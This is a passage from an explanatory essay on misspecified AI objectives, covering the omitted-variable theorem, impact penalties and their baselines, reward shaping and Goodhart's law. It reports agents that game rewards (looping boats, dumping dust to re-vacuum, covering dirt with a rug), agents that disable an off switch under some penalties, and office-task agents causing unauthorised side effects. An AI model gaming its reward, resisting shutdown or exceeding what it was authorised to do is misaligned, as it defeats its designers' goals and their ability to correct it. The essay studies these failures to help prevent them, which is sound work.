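The vinegar came from bad data. To fit 500 gallons under the calorie limit, the cards must also have given vinegar at most 3 calories a gallon. The bouillon cubes came from the lack of a salt limit in the nutritional requirements, not from a data error. Dantzig dissolved four cubes in a cup of hot water, spat out the brine, and asked his doctor why there was no limit. The doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much salt. The requirements were adequate for human readers, who would supply the limit themselves. Limiting bran then moved the problem to the nearest substitute, as one-off corrections often do.

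The same thing happens in textbook problems. In *Optimized Diet*, a restaurant must add vitamins and fibre to its dishes at the lowest cost, and the optimum includes 290 grams of old pickled cucumber per dish. Such errors are harmless as long as someone checks the solution before using it.

### Why missing variables go to extremes

Russell (2014) pointed out in *Of myths and moonshine* that if a system optimises a function of $n$ variables and the objective depends on only $k$ of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

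An objective creates an incentive to change a variable it omits only when that variable shares resources with the rewarded ones. For example, if a cleaning robot earns reward only for clean floors, steering around the cat takes time it could have used for cleaning. The optimiser reduces any use of time or battery that doesn't earn reward as far as it can. It has no incentive to change the colour of the curtains, which uses neither.

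Suppose the robot spends $a$ hours a day on floors and $b$ on windows, with $a + b = 2$. The owner's utility is $U = \ln a + \ln b$, so each extra minute on a task adds less than the one before, and utility falls without limit as the time on either task approaches zero. The robot starts with an hour on each, and its reward depends only on $a$.

| Floors $a$ | Windows $b$ | Owner's utility $U$ |
|---|---|---|
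| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | −0.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.29 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | −1.66 |
| 1.99 | 0.01 | −3.92 |

Taking the first six minutes from the windows barely lowers $U$. After that $U$ falls faster, and each tenfold cut in window time lowers it by about another 2.3, without limit. If the robot had started with only half an hour on floors, the same reward would first have raised $U$ from −0.29 to 0, and an owner who checked at that point would have seen the reward working well.

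### The omitted-variable theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. The state of their world is a list of $L$ attributes, and they assume the following:

- The person's utility $U(s)$ is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- A state is feasible if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and also rises with every attribute. Improving anything therefore uses up some of a shared budget.
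- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The proxy, which is the robot's stated objective, rises continuously with $J$ of the attributes and ignores the rest, where $J < L$.
- The robot pushes the proxy towards its highest feasible value, and nobody changes the proxy.

If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and score higher.

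A floor may be tolerable, so this alone does not prove harm. The main theorem uses a condition on what people want, which is that for every utility level $u$, the feasible states with $U(s) \ge u$ form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or bad. This condition holds if and only if every incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage, meaning that for any $u$, however low, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to $u$ or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

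The robot's two hours show how the proof works. Take $u = -1.66$. Among the feasible states at least that good, compactness guarantees that one has the highest proxy score, and here it is $a = 1.9$, $b = 0.1$. From there the robot can take a little more time from the windows and give it to the floors. The new state scores higher than every state with $U \ge -1.66$. The robot will eventually reach a score at least that high, so it must end up somewhere worse than −1.66. The same argument works for any other $u$. (The theorem lets attributes take any real value above their floors. With logarithms the floor is zero, but the reasoning is the same.)

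Conversely, if the set of acceptable states is unbounded, there is an incomplete proxy that the robot can maximize while it keeps returning to acceptable states. For example, an owner with $U = a + b$ does not care how the robot divides its time, so rewarding floors alone does no harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulated a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. If the reward counts only revenue and engagement, the optimum sets those two at 7.07 each and the others at zero, so utility is 14.1. Setting all four at 5 would give a utility of 20. In the simulation, utility rose at first and then fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes the reward included.

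Several of the theorem's assumptions fail in ordinary use. Training eventually stops, and if it stops early, the loss may be only the 0.01 in the table's second row. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* lists the theorem among works on limiting how hard a system optimises. The worst level an attribute can reach is often tolerable, since windows can only get so dirty. Some attributes improve together, as when vacuuming removes both dust and allergens. People also revise objectives.

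A theorem about unlimited loss is also little help in judging how bad a particular loss is. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose two reference points. The first is the outcome if nobody had deployed the agent. An agent that does worse than this is detrimental, but a robot that knocks over a vase can be detrimental without being catastrophic. The second is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. They measure severity by how far the outcome falls from the first point towards the second. Most errors by a cleaning robot would be very small on that scale.

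The theorem suggests two repairs, the first of which is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of budget spent on it, which is $1/a$ for floors and $1/b$ for windows. If the robot starts with half an hour on floors and an hour and a half on windows, the sensitivities are 2 and 0.67, so the owner should reward floors until the two are equal. Updating the proxy often enough guarantees improvement, but only if the robot wastes nothing. A wasteful robot might sacrifice a lot of window time to gain a few seconds of floor time, and if the robot is as wasteful as possible, the owner can do no better than switch it off at once.

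The other repair is to hold every omitted attribute at its present value, so that any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. This rules out useful trades, because a robot that must keep its window time fixed could never increase its floor time from half an hour to an hour. It also requires knowing which attributes were omitted.

### Penalising lost options

A *side effect* is a change to the world that the stated objective neither rewards nor penalises. Designers cannot list every bad side effect in advance, for much the same reason that early AI researchers could not list everything an action leaves unchanged (the frame problem). An *impact penalty* instead discourages change in general. This is a reasonable default because, as Marklund and colleagues observe, past human activity has often improved the world, so its present state carries information about what people want. For example,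 a random change to a tidy room will probably make it worse.

Most proposals have the form

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $s'$ is a baseline state for comparison, $d$ measures the deviation from it, and $\beta$ is a weight. The task reward should be large enough to justify breaking eggs for an omelette, while the penalty should outweigh the second or two that a robot saves by walking through a vase.

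Simply counting differences would treat a moved chair like a smashed vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, count lost options instead. They define $R(x;y)$, the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$, as the expected value of $\gamma_r^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps the agent needs on its best route. If $\gamma_r = 1$, this is the probability of ever getting there. *Relative reachability* is the average loss over all states:

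$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

Suppose a room has three vases, each whole or broken, giving eight arrangements for every position of the robot. With $\gamma_r = 1$, breaking one vase makes half of all states unreachable, so relative reachability gives a deviation of 0.5. Breaking all three leaves one arrangement in eight, for a deviation of 0.875. A cruder measure, which checks only whether the robot can return to the baseline, gives 1 in both cases, so a robot that must break one vase has no incentive to spare the others. Relative reachability only reduces this problem, because each additional broken vase adds less to the deviation. The second adds 0.25 and the third 0.125, and in a room with ten vases the last would add about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, but then people have to supply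 some of the values that the penalty was supposed to replace.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with auxiliary reward functions $R_i$. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the highest expected return the agent could earn under $R_i$ after taking action $a$, and let $\varnothing$ mean doing nothing. *Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, uses the reward

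$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The auxiliary rewards can be random, because an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals often remains able to pursue the right one too. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every objective that involves vases, presumably including the one the designer left out.

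The weight $\lambda$ has to be small enough that the agent still gains by finishing its task. In Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the goal usually gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode. The agent could attain nothing else afterwards, so the fraction in the formula equalled 1 and the net reward was $1 - \lambda$. At the default $\lambda$ of 0.67, this was 0.33. When $\lambda$ was above 1, the net reward was negative and the agent never finished.

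A third version starts from the reason side effects matter, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, add a reward for being able to complete a future task $i$, drawn with probability $F(i)$:

$$r_{aux}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big].$$

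Here $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps to the goal of task $i$, and $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that. Every state is equally likely to be the goal. If the agent breaks a vase, it therefore loses the share of the reward that comes from tasks that need the vase intact.

### Choosing a baseline

The most obvious baseline is the starting state, but it penalises the agent for changes it did not cause. In the 2018 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten it, every state that contains the dish is out of reach, so agents with option-based penalties and this baseline took the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. These agents scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the designer's ideal, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

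The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats in that world too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. But suppose a vase is about to fall off the belt and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so a saved vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Agents in the experiment collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt to be smashed, a behavior called *offsetting*. They stopped doing this when the penalty counted only irreversible losses, since an agent holding an intact vase can still break it later.

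Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized only once for each change, so it has no reason to undo it. However, this comparison can miss delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling by the next step. It will then break even if the robot does nothing, so the robot isn't penalized for the breakage. The usual fix is to simulate future inaction from both the state after the action and the state after doing nothing, then compare the results.

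Even that can fail, as an example from the 2020 paper shows. An agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues went back to comparing against inaction from the start and changed the future-task reward to $\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}$, where $s'$ is the inaction state. The agent now gets credit for keeping a task possible only to the extent that the task would have been possible if it had done nothing. They proved that in deterministic environments no policy earns more of this auxiliary reward than doing nothing, which removes the incentive to interfere.

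The change also allows offsetting again, which is useful when the agent closes the door, since opening it was only a means to the task, but harmful when the agent smashes the rescued vase and defeats the task's purpose. A baseline does not distinguish between these cases. One proposed repair is to keep rewarding the agent while the task remains complete. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for real side effects. Many tasks also have no point of completion, and an agent that earns reward for as long as it runs has a reason to avoid shutdown.

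The possibility of shutdown is also a reason to penalise gains in ability as well as losses. If someone will switch the agent off when it does nothing, disabling the switch increases what the agent can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone permits it. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch under loss-only versions of both relative reachability and AUP, but not under versions that penalised all change. However, penalising all change also penalises a robot for making a room easier to move around in. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline and penalises only negative changes, which avoids that problem but seems to bring back the incentive to disable the switch.

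### Results in small worlds

Turner and colleagues compared versions of AUP on five gridworlds, which tested for pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, offsetting and interference. Only the full method, with the stepwise baseline, a penalty on all change and forward simulation, passed all five. Relative reachability failed the offsetting and off-switch tests. Five random auxiliary rewards were enough for AUP to pass the crate test.

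The full method relied on a perfect model of the environment. A version that learned without one failed the off-switch test because its penalty compared disabling the switch with waiting only one step. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent is on, with $\gamma = 0.996$. Disabling the switch now is worth $1/(1-\gamma) = 250$. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The unscaled penalty is therefore only 1, although continued inaction would have ended in shutdown.

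The test results for the future-task method are average counts of interference or side effects per episode. The last two columns are for tasks in which the agent collects coins and may trap boxes against walls on the way.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
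| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding an agent for staying able to return to the start fails whenever the task requires an irreversible step, such as collecting a coin, because the agent then loses that reward whatever else it does. The neural network approximation still removed about two thirds of the side effects in the largest puzzle.

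These results show that the incentives work as intended when the designer can tune the penalty well. In the 2018 tests, Krakovna and colleagues chose the $\beta$ for each environment that scored best on the designer's true preferences, but a real designer would not have that score. The more practical 2020 rule uses the largest $\beta$ that still lets the agent finish its task.

### Objections to penalising change

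Doing nothing is not always safe. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway, where inaction causes a crash. The 2018 paper notes that on a winding road, a stepwise baseline would not penalise the car for spilling coffee, because it compares the car's action with doing nothing, which would crash the car and spill the coffee anyway. A baseline such as "follow the road" would be better, but someone has to write one for each task.

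Chaotic environments cause a different problem. If every movement eventually changes the weather, every action looks like a large impact. A high impact penalty then stops the agent from acting at all, while a penalty low enough to let it act may also let it cause serious harm. Lindner and colleagues argue that the problem will be worse for more capable agents, because they can predict more of their actions' distant consequences.

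A measure of change also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Throwing away a mouldy pizza and throwing away a passport each remove one object from the house, so under uniform weights they receive about the same penalty. And all three formulas measure the agent's options, not the owner's, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out for AUP and future tasks. A robot that keeps its owner's house keys in its dust bag loses almost no options, because it can put them back at any time, but the owner cannot leave the house.

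*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) recasts the problem as a game in which the person reveals the true objective only after the agent has been acting for a while. The agent's best policy is to maximise expected performance over the plausible objectives. This framing gives impact penalties a clearer purpose and suggests that the auxiliary goals should resemble things people might ask for, but it does not settle who decides which objectives are plausible. Any satisfactory penalty will probably need some information about human preferences, though perhaps much less than a complete objective.

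### From gridworlds to language models

Exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, which limits it to very small worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which simple rules make patterns of cells grow and die. Its environments have billions of states, so there are more than $10^{18}$ pairs. An agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns, and the side-effect score measures how much it disturbs green cells, which the reward ignores. According to the paper, impact penalties needed more research before they could be used in such environments.

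Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. To create this reward, they let an agent explore at random and trained a network to compress what it saw into one number. The reward was not designed to have any connection to green cells. They compared AUP with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained without a penalty. In the best of four tasks, AUP agents caused 28% as many side effects as PPO agents. In a task with randomly spawning cells, they caused 39% as many and earned 111% of PPO's reward. In the other two tasks, they caused about 75% and 63% as many, and in the task with the 63% result they also earned less reward than PPO.

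This is good evidence that the idea can work beyond toy examples, but the agents were playing levels they had trained on. With a high enough final penalty weight, they stopped moving. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave poor results, which surprised Turner and colleagues because adding more rewards had helped in gridworlds.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to language-model agents. It keeps the comparison with a cautious default action but replaces the auxiliary values with scores from a group of overseers, and it adjusts the penalty weight as losses occur.

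Other recent work measures side effects without trying to penalise them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 simulated office tasks and found unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 12.8% among runs that achieved the goal, and checking only for success would have missed the side effects in those runs. Ambiguous instructions made side effects more likely, but clear tasks with built-in traps still averaged 8.4%. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent completes an innocent request but also causes harm, such as by deleting unrelated files.

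The office benchmark scores a change by whether the user authorised it. No measure of reachability can capture this, because deleting a file removes the same number of options whether or not the user gave permission.

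## Adding intermediate rewards

An objective can rank every outcome correctly and still be of little use for training. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 10 points for emptying its dust bag into a bin 20 steps away, and nothing for anything else. If every step is a choice between two directions and only one sequence leads to the bin, a robot that chooses at random gets there about once in a million attempts. Every other attempt scores zero, even if it almost reaches the bin, so the robot learns nothing from it.

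A reward is *sparse* if the agent rarely receives it. Booth, Knox and colleagues observe that rewards that match the true measure of success are often sparse, so experts replace them with denser ones. *Reward shaping* means adding intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn.

Intermediate rewards can greatly reduce the number of samples a learner needs. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyses a simple learner on a line of states, with the reward $n_1 + 1$ steps to the right of the start and $n_2$ states to the left of the start. With the end reward alone, the learner needs at least $2^{n_1} - 1$ samples on average. Adding a bonus for exploring cuts this to $n_1(n_1 + n_2 + 2)$, and combining that bonus with shaping cuts it to at most $n_1 + n_2 + 2$. When $n_1$ and $n_2$ are both 20, these figures are about a million, 840 and 42. *Unpacking Reward Shaping*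 (Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano, 2022) also proves that shaping improves sample efficiency, but only for particular choices of the added reward.

### The brick, the bicycle and the boat

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 150 steps (7.5 seconds). When the only reward was 1 point for each step the bricks were stacked, the arm never learned the task. When it also earned 0.25 per step for lifting the brick 3 centimetres, it slowly learned to grasp. Adding 0.125 for reaching the brick made it learn to grasp much faster, but it still didn't learn to stack. It did so only when the reward also rose smoothly as the fingers neared the brick and as the brick neared its place on the other brick.

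Several of their earlier attempts at a reward function failed. In one, the arm flipped the brick over because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes that reward as the height of the brick's bottom face, which flipping raises. In another, the arm would not stack the brick because stacking meant losing the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

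Flipping the brick earned the stated reward efficiently, so the reward formula was at fault. Never letting go of the brick looks more like a failure of learning, because holding it for a whole attempt earns at most 37.5 points, at 0.25 a step, while policies that stacked reliably averaged over 100.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then drive it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. According to their account, quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Part of every circle heads towards the goal, so the agent could collect the reward for ever without getting any nearer.

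OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar loop in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent instead circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more than human players on average. Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. But OpenAI describes no separate reward for finishing that the targets could have supplemented, so the targets look more like a measurable stand-in, or proxy, for winning the race.

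Russell and Norvig (1995) described an earlier version of the robot that dumps its dust and vacuums it up again. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, they warned that a clever agent scored on the amount of dirt it cleans up will bring in a load every morning and quickly clean it up. They would rather measure how clean the floor is, but admit that weighing the dirt is easier.

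### A loop in numbers

Suppose the owner of the robot with the distant bin adds 1 point for every pickup, since picking up dust is part of the job. The robot can now tip its dust onto the floor, vacuum it up and repeat, earning a point every second step. If a reward that arrives after $n$ steps counts for $\gamma^n$, with $\gamma = 0.95$, the two policies are worth

$$\text{loop: } \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2} \approx 9.3, \qquad \text{bin: } 10\,\gamma^{20} \approx 3.6.$$

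The robot never goes to the bin. The owner could fix this by raising the prize above about 26 or cutting the bonus below 0.39, but either change works only for this distance. If the bin is 40 steps away, the prize has to exceed 72, so a reward tuned in a small flat can fail in a larger house.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this problem at any distance. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which is usually a guess at how promising the state is. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

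$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gains potential when it enters a promising state and gives it back when it leaves. Along any sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, the extra rewards add up to

$$\gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^3\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots$$

The term $\gamma^2\Phi(s_1)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the later potentials cancel in the same way. After $N$ steps only $\gamma^{N+1}\Phi(s_N) - \gamma\Phi(s_0)$ remains. If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, the part with $s_N$ shrinks to nothing. If the run does end, the designer removes that part by setting the potential of every final state to zero. Each policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, $-\gamma\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent starts.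 The policies keep their order, and the best one stays the best. (Most texts leave the first reward undiscounted, which makes the constant $-\Phi(s_0)$.)

For the robot, let $\Phi$ be 1 when the dust is in the bag and 0 when it is on the floor or in the bin. The added reward is then $0.95$ for vacuuming, $-1$ for tipping the dust out, and $-0.05$ for each step the dust stays in the bag.

| Policy | Prize only | With 1 point per pickup | With potential-based shaping |
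|---|---|---|---|
| Tip out and vacuum for ever | 0 | 9.26 | −0.95 |
| Wait for ever | 0 | 0 | −0.95 |
| Carry the dust to the bin | 3.58 | 3.58 | 2.63 |

The last column is the first column minus 0.95, so the robot should go to the bin for any prize above zero. Vacuuming still earns a positive reward because the theorem fixes only the total across steps. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common statement that a cycle generates no shaping reward, since individual steps in the cycle can have positive shaping rewards.

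The rule about final states is easy to overlook. Suppose the prize is only 2 points and the run also ends if the robot falls down the stairs, which are one step away. If the designer leaves the potential at 1 for a robot that falls with dust in its bag, the fall is worth −0.05 in total and the trip to the bin is worth −0.23, so falling becomes the better choice.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from rescaling the reward, any other transformation can make some bad policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. The robot's pickup bonus of 0.3, for example, is safe only because the owner knows how far away the bin is. The converse matters for the newer practice of having language models write reward functions. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its generated rewards lack the potential-based form and so aren't guaranteed to preserve the optimal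 policy. Even a one-time milestone bonus may change which course an agent prefers, and bonuses at every step can make it delay finishing.

The theorem holds for any potential, including a useless one. The best choice is the true value of each state, meaning the highest return the agent can expect from there, but a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues approximated them on a grid where each move gives a reward of −1 and succeeds 80% of the time. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 and negated the result. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several common algorithms, a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them that uses $\Phi$ as its initial estimate of value, which experience can later correct.

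### Learners that fall short of the optimum

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that the theorem concerns only the optimal policies, and that a bad potential can slow learning without limit.

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured such effects on a 9-by-9 grid where a line of lava with one opening separates the agent from its goal. The agent sees at most a 7-by-7 area, and stepping into lava ends the attempt with no prize. They trained the agent with PPO ten times for each kind of reward.

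| Extra reward | Final success | Attempts ending in lava, early training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 22.5% |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 61% | 53.3% |
| Potential from shortest safe path | 93% | 28.9% |
| Bonus for approaching, no charge for retreating | 0% | 7.7% |

The last row uses the reward from the bicycle example. No agent learned the task in ten runs with this reward, or in ten more runs in a maze with a wall instead of lava. The agents looped in almost every attempt. The potential based on straight-line distance used the same measurements but also penalized retreating. That made learning possible, though it gave no detectable advantage over having no extra reward. The shortest-path potential did help, because it led the agent through the opening.

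The lava deaths follow from the rule about final states. Both potentials rise from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and the rule requires them to be 0 in the lava too. With the straight-line potential, an agent halfway to the goal therefore gets an immediate extra reward of 0.5 for stepping into lava, but only about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The discounted extra rewards over a whole attempt add up to the same total either way, so lava is never optimal, but an agent that has barely begun to learn does not yet know what the rest of the attempt is worth. These deaths only waste time in a simulator, but they matter when training a physical robot, and the theorem does not rule them out.

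Even with the better potential, the shortest-path one, three of ten runs never learned in the maze with the wall when the agent had a 5-by-5 view, although all ten runs without shaping did. In the failed runs, attempts that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward than attempts that reached the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential so that the agent lost reward by standing still, but two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

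Popov and colleagues avoided intermediate rewards by starting each attempt at a random point along a successful run, so that the arm was often close to finishing. The arm then learned to stack from the end reward alone, within a million steps. The method needs a person or an earlier agent that can already do at least part of the task, but it leaves the objective as the designer wrote it.

### A sound bonus on a faulty objective

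Potential-based shaping preserves the optimum of the designer's original objective, even if that objective is wrong. In the robot's loop, the main reward was right and only the bonus was wrong. If the owner had rewarded only pickups, tipping out the dust would have been optimal from the start and would have stayed optimal under every potential. Similarly, adding a potential to the CoastRunners score would not have made circling the lagoon any less rewarding.

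*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) presents a small test of this situation. A robot on a 5-by-5 grid has 40 steps to deal with four dirty cells. It can vacuum up one load at a time and carry it to a bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, up to 24, while the true objective is the number of loads in the bin. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that always used the rug scored 24.0 on the sensor and delivered no loads, while one that carried dirt to the bin scored 23.9 and delivered 3.6 loads.

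Osei then trained an agent on changes in the sensor's count, with potential-based shaping that guided it towards the nearest dirt or the bin. Its final policy scored 23, covered dirt in two cells and delivered no loads. A second agent had the same rewards but lost 2 points each time it covered dirt, and 2 more if the attempt ended with a load still in its bag. It also scored 23, but it covered no dirt and delivered two of the four loads.

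Osei calls this a constraint, though it is a penalty with a fixed weight. The second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty was not the only difference between the agents. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote the demonstrations and the agent slid back towards delivering nothing, which suggests that the demonstrations accounted for much of the improvement. Both agents trained on a single layout.

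The study also gives an exact formula for the gap. Over a whole attempt, the rise in the sensor's count equals the loads delivered plus the penalised events. For the second agent this is 3 = 2 + 1. Since it covered nothing, the one event must be a load left in the bag, although Osei writes that the policy abandoned none. (The first agent's tally lists a rise of two, but a final score of 23 implies three.)

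If the formula holds, a designer who can detect every covered cell and every undelivered load can calculate the true objective by subtraction. The second agent's reward therefore contained the true objective, even though Osei never supplied it directly. By the same formula, a hard cap of $K$ such events would guarantee deliveries of at least the sensor's rise minus $K$, but Osei did not train an agent with such a cap. Both the penalty and the cap require the designer to know every way to fool the sensor. If the robot could also push dirt under a cupboard, the sensor's count would rise with no delivery and no penalty.

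## Choosing a proxy and deciding how hard to optimise it

The sensor in Osei's gridworld, like the targets in CoastRunners, was a proxy for what the designer wanted. Designers use proxies because what they want is usually hard or impossible to measure. A proxy can be accurate when they choose it but become inaccurate once a machine optimises it. In ordinary cleaning, fewer visible dirty patches mean a cleaner floor, but a robot optimising that measure can learn to cover the patches with the rug instead of cleaning them.

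The economist Charles Goodhart described this effect in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, writing that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Most people know *Goodhart's law* in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's shorter version, that a measure which becomes a target is no longer a good measure. Neither version gives the cause of the collapse or the amount of pressure needed to produce it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, each of which calls for a different remedy.

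### Four mechanisms

Suppose a manufacturer gives a thousand settings of its cleaning robot a short trial each and ships the one with the best score. Some trials take place in easier rooms than others. The winner is probably good, but it probably also had an easy room, so it will do worse in customers' homes than in its trial. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *regressional* Goodhart. They regard it as unavoidable because every inexact measure contains some error, and choosing high scores also favours errors that raise the score.

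*Extremal* Goodhart is a failure of extrapolation. A robot that covers more floor per hour usually leaves a cleaner house, so the manufacturer might reward speed. An optimiser may then find a setting that crosses every room in two minutes and picks up nothing. The link between speed and cleanliness held only over the range of speeds already observed. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act on, this failure is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

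In *causal* Goodhart, someone changes the measure without affecting the goal. A full dust bag correlates with a clean floor because vacuuming produces both, but filling the bag with sand does not clean the floor. A learned measure can have the same flaw. Answer length may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be long. In that case, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out, selecting for length gives longer answers that are no better.

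*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the bounty on dead cobras that the British authorities supposedly offered in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. A cleaning firm that paid its staff by the bag of dust could expect similar behaviour. A robot that tips out its own dust isn't an adversary, because its only goal is the one its designer wrote.

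Repeating the trials would reduce the manufacturer's noise problem but would not reveal the sand in the bag. To find the sand, someone has to ask what else could raise the measure. Extrapolation errors are a reason to keep the machine close to behaviour that people have already checked, as most of the methods later in this section do.

### Selecting on noise

Let $G$ be the true value of an option and $\xi$ the measurement error, so that the score is $M = G + \xi$. Suppose $G$ and $\xi$ are independent standard normal variables, with mean 0 and variance 1. If an option scores 4, its true value and its error add up to 4. They have the same distribution, so by symmetry each has an expected value of 2. In general, for normal variables with mean 0,

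$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\xi^2}\, m.$$

If the error had half the standard deviation of the true value, an option scoring 4 would have an expected true value of 3.2.

A designer who knows these variances can correct for the error, and one who doesn't still gains from selecting. With equal variances, the highest-scoring of 10 random options has an average score of about 2.2 and an average true value of about 1.1. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, the averages are about 4.6 and 2.3. Harder selection therefore still raises the true value, though only by about half as much as the score.

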